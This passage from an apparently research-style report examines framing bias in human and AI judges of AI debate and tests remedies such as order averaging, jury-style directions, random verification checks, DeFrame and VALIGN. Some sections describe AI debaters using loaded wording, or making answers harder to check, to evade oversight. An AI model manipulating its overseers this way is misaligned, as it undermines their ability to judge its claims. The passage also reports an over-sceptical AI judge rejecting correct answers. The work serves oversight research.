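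Unlike a fixed correction, averaging adapts to each judge. Rahman and colleagues found that whether the correct debater spoke first affected GPT-4o more than Qwen-2.5-7B. The preference for longer answers also differs between model families, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a correction tuned to one provider's models may not work on another's.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders can't remove slant that works in either position, such as loaded wording. When debaters take turns, swapping the finished texts would put replies before the arguments they answer. The debaters would have to argue again in the reverse order, or write at the same time, as the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study did. People can't read a case afresh the second time, so human oversight needs separate judges for each order.

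Judges could also score each piece of evidence before choosing a side, so that a gripping story has less influence on how much weight they give each fact. Mock jurors who made a judgement after every block of evidence relied less on stories. But scoring can let small slants add up. If a debater's wording makes each of ten facts seem stronger by 0.2 in log-odds, the total shift of 2 moves a judge from even odds to 88 per cent. Judges could also count repeated evidence more than once, unless they used a checklist to mark which entries overlap.

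### Directions that improve judgement or only add doubt

Courts often warn jurors about unreliable kinds of evidence. *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021) tested two such warnings on 411 British adults who read about a murder case with two eyewitnesses. In the strong version of the case, both witnesses independently identified the defendant straight after the attack. In the weak version, one identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who read the weak version chose not guilty.

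Some participants first read a basic warning that honest and convincing witnesses can be wrong. Others read a "training" direction, which described experiments on false memories and explained how such memories form. The basic warning had no significant effect on verdicts. The training direction cut guilty verdicts from 41.2 to 23.5 per cent in the weak case but barely changed them in the strong case, from 72.1 to 73.3 per cent. The gap between the cases grew from 31 to 50 percentage points. However, the difference in the direction's effect on the two cases just missed statistical significance, so the finding needs replicating.

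Helm gave the directions before the evidence because jurors build a story as they listen, and a later warning has to compete with that story. Debate judges could likewise see examples of slant, with explanations, before the first argument. But the experiment concerned memory, and a lesson about witnesses who talk to each other may be easier to apply than one about loaded words.

Other instructions have made people more doubtful without helping them tell strong evidence from weak. New Jersey's courts introduced a detailed instruction on eyewitness evidence in 2012, and *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* reports this result from one experiment on it. A judge who reacted the same way to a warning about slant would distrust both debaters and learn less from either.

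Instructions to be sceptical can also worsen AI judges' decisions. Elasky and colleagues found that a judge of programming solutions sometimes rejected answers that both debaters had correctly accepted. It had made up its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. When the researchers removed the instructions to be sceptical from its prompt, its macro-F1 score rose by 8.2 points in consultancy but by only 1.4 points in debate, and the debate increase could be due to chance.

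### Checks with a known failure rate

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method in which a person accepts an AI system's claim only after it passes a series of small checks. Each check can go wrong in two ways. A false claim might pass even if the person does the check correctly, and the probability of this is at most q. The person might also do the check incorrectly, so let c be the minimum probability of doing it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so:

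chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

One of their examples is a randomised test of a large matrix multiplication, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time however the AI system replies, so q is 0.5. If a person does 99 per cent of checks correctly, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and five in a row with probability at most 0.505⁵, or 3.3 per cent.

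Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake. If the AI system always answers adequately, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least cⁿ. The table applies both formulas to five checks.

| Checks done correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| 70% | 11.6% | 16.8% |

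Framing can lower c, the minimum reliability of a person's check. Zhang and colleagues say this minimum must hold even if the AI system presents accurate answers in a way that makes them harder to check. Their requirement is stricter than Geoffrey Irving's allowance for errors on a small share of questions, because it applies to every check. If jargon cut a person's success rate from 99 to 70 per cent, the upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim would more than triple. Using ten checks would bring that limit down to 1.3 per cent, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would fall to 2.8 per cent.

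The method offers some protection against selective evidence because the person draws the checks at random from a complete list made in advance, so the AI system can't steer all of them towards the parts of its case that look best. If the shop's manager had a complete list of database connections, they could test the claim that the program released every one by checking a random sample from the list.

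Random checks can take a long time to find one flaw. In another example, a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and might violate only one. If the reviewer does 90 per cent of the checks correctly, the claim that the schedule has no conflicts must pass 332 random checks to keep the chance of wrongly accepting it below 5 per cent. Inspecting all 100 requirements would be quicker.

A list like this can't settle whether the update or the surge better explains the failure, and Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees. They also haven't tested whether people can do the checks reliably, so the success rates in these examples are assumptions.

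### Two methods for AI judges

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has an AI model answer a question, restate it in the opposite frame, write a guideline for treating both versions consistently, and then revise its answer. For example, the model might compare a claim that men are more rational than women with one that women are more emotional than men.

Across eight models, this method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative wordings by an average of 92 per cent on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. It isn't clear how much the opposite wording contributed. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lim and colleagues compared the full method with a version with only the guideline and revision. Adding the opposite wording reduced the difference from 3.4 to 0.2 on BBQ's scale for questions about disability, but only from 2.8 to 2.5 for questions about gender. For questions about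 race, the difference stayed at 0.8 in magnitude.

The BBQ result also comes from questions that lack the information needed to choose between two people, so the correct answer is always "unknown". A model that always answered this way would get a perfect score. A debate judge, however, has to reach a verdict when the evidence supports one. Emphasis framing also often has no exact opposite to restate.

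Hwang and colleagues developed VALIGN, which changes a model's internal activity as it reads, without further training. They first ask the model what values guide its decisions and record its internal activity as it answers. They then compare its activity on plain and reframed dilemmas to find the four directions in which vividness and time framing change it most. When the model faces a new dilemma, VALIGN adds an instruction to rely on its core values, pushes its activity towards the recorded pattern and removes the four framing directions.

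The table shows how often reframing changed the models' decisions. The last two columns average over all the types of framing in the benchmark.

| Model | Value-laden descriptions, before → after VALIGN | All framings, before → after VALIGN | All framings, with an instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% → 12.8% | 28.6% → 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% → 31.5% | 21.9% → 18.2% | 52.3% |
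| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% → 32.5% | 32.3% → 21.1% | 53.1% |

VALIGN helped Llama far more than it helped Mistral. With VALIGN, value-laden descriptions still changed about 21 per cent of both Mistral's and Qwen's decisions, more than neutral paraphrases changed without it. Telling the models to be objective made their decisions change much more often. Random choices between two options would change about half the time, so this instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions in general.

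A model that always chose the same option would never change its decision, so a lower rate of changed decisions doesn't by itself mean better judgement. Relying on stable values could make a debate judge keep its first opinion when it should change its mind. Removing the judge's sensitivity to time could also remove useful content, since some of that sensitivity is reasonable.

### A test in two parts

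A test of any of these remedies should measure both whether the judge resists framing and whether it still responds to the facts. Resistance can be measured by holding the facts and inferences fixed, slanting each side in turn and measuring the framing shift. Liu and colleagues' detective debates are a starting point because both debaters draw on a fixed pool of evidence, but the test would have to leave out the extra reasons and fallacies in those debates.

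The second part keeps the presentation as similar as possible and changes the facts. In the shop's case, a researcher could change the fourth fact so that the page had also failed on the two earlier busy days, before anyone installed the update. The surge would then be the better explanation, and the verdict should move. The size of that movement can use the same scale as the framing shift:

content shift = ½ × (share blaming the update when the facts favour it − share blaming the update when the facts favour the surge)

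If 80 per cent of judges blame the update in the original case and 30 per cent do so in the changed one, the content shift is 25 points. Their average accuracy is also 25 points above chance. A judge who ignores everything passes the first part with a framing shift of zero, but also has a content shift of zero. Chun and Elkins's experiment with credit scores included both parts but had no debaters.

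The test should use debaters who can reply to each other's slant, and researchers should repeat it after training, because debaters may find new kinds of slant that get around the remedy. The test should also compare the content shift with and without the remedy. In the earlier example, where the truth had a 15-point advantage, judges were right 56.4 per cent of the time when only the wrong side used slant. A warning that makes judges doubt everything might cut the framing shift from 8.6 points to 2 and the content shift from 15 to 3. The first part of the test would show that the framing shift had fallen by more than three-quarters, but accuracy would have dropped to 51 per cent.
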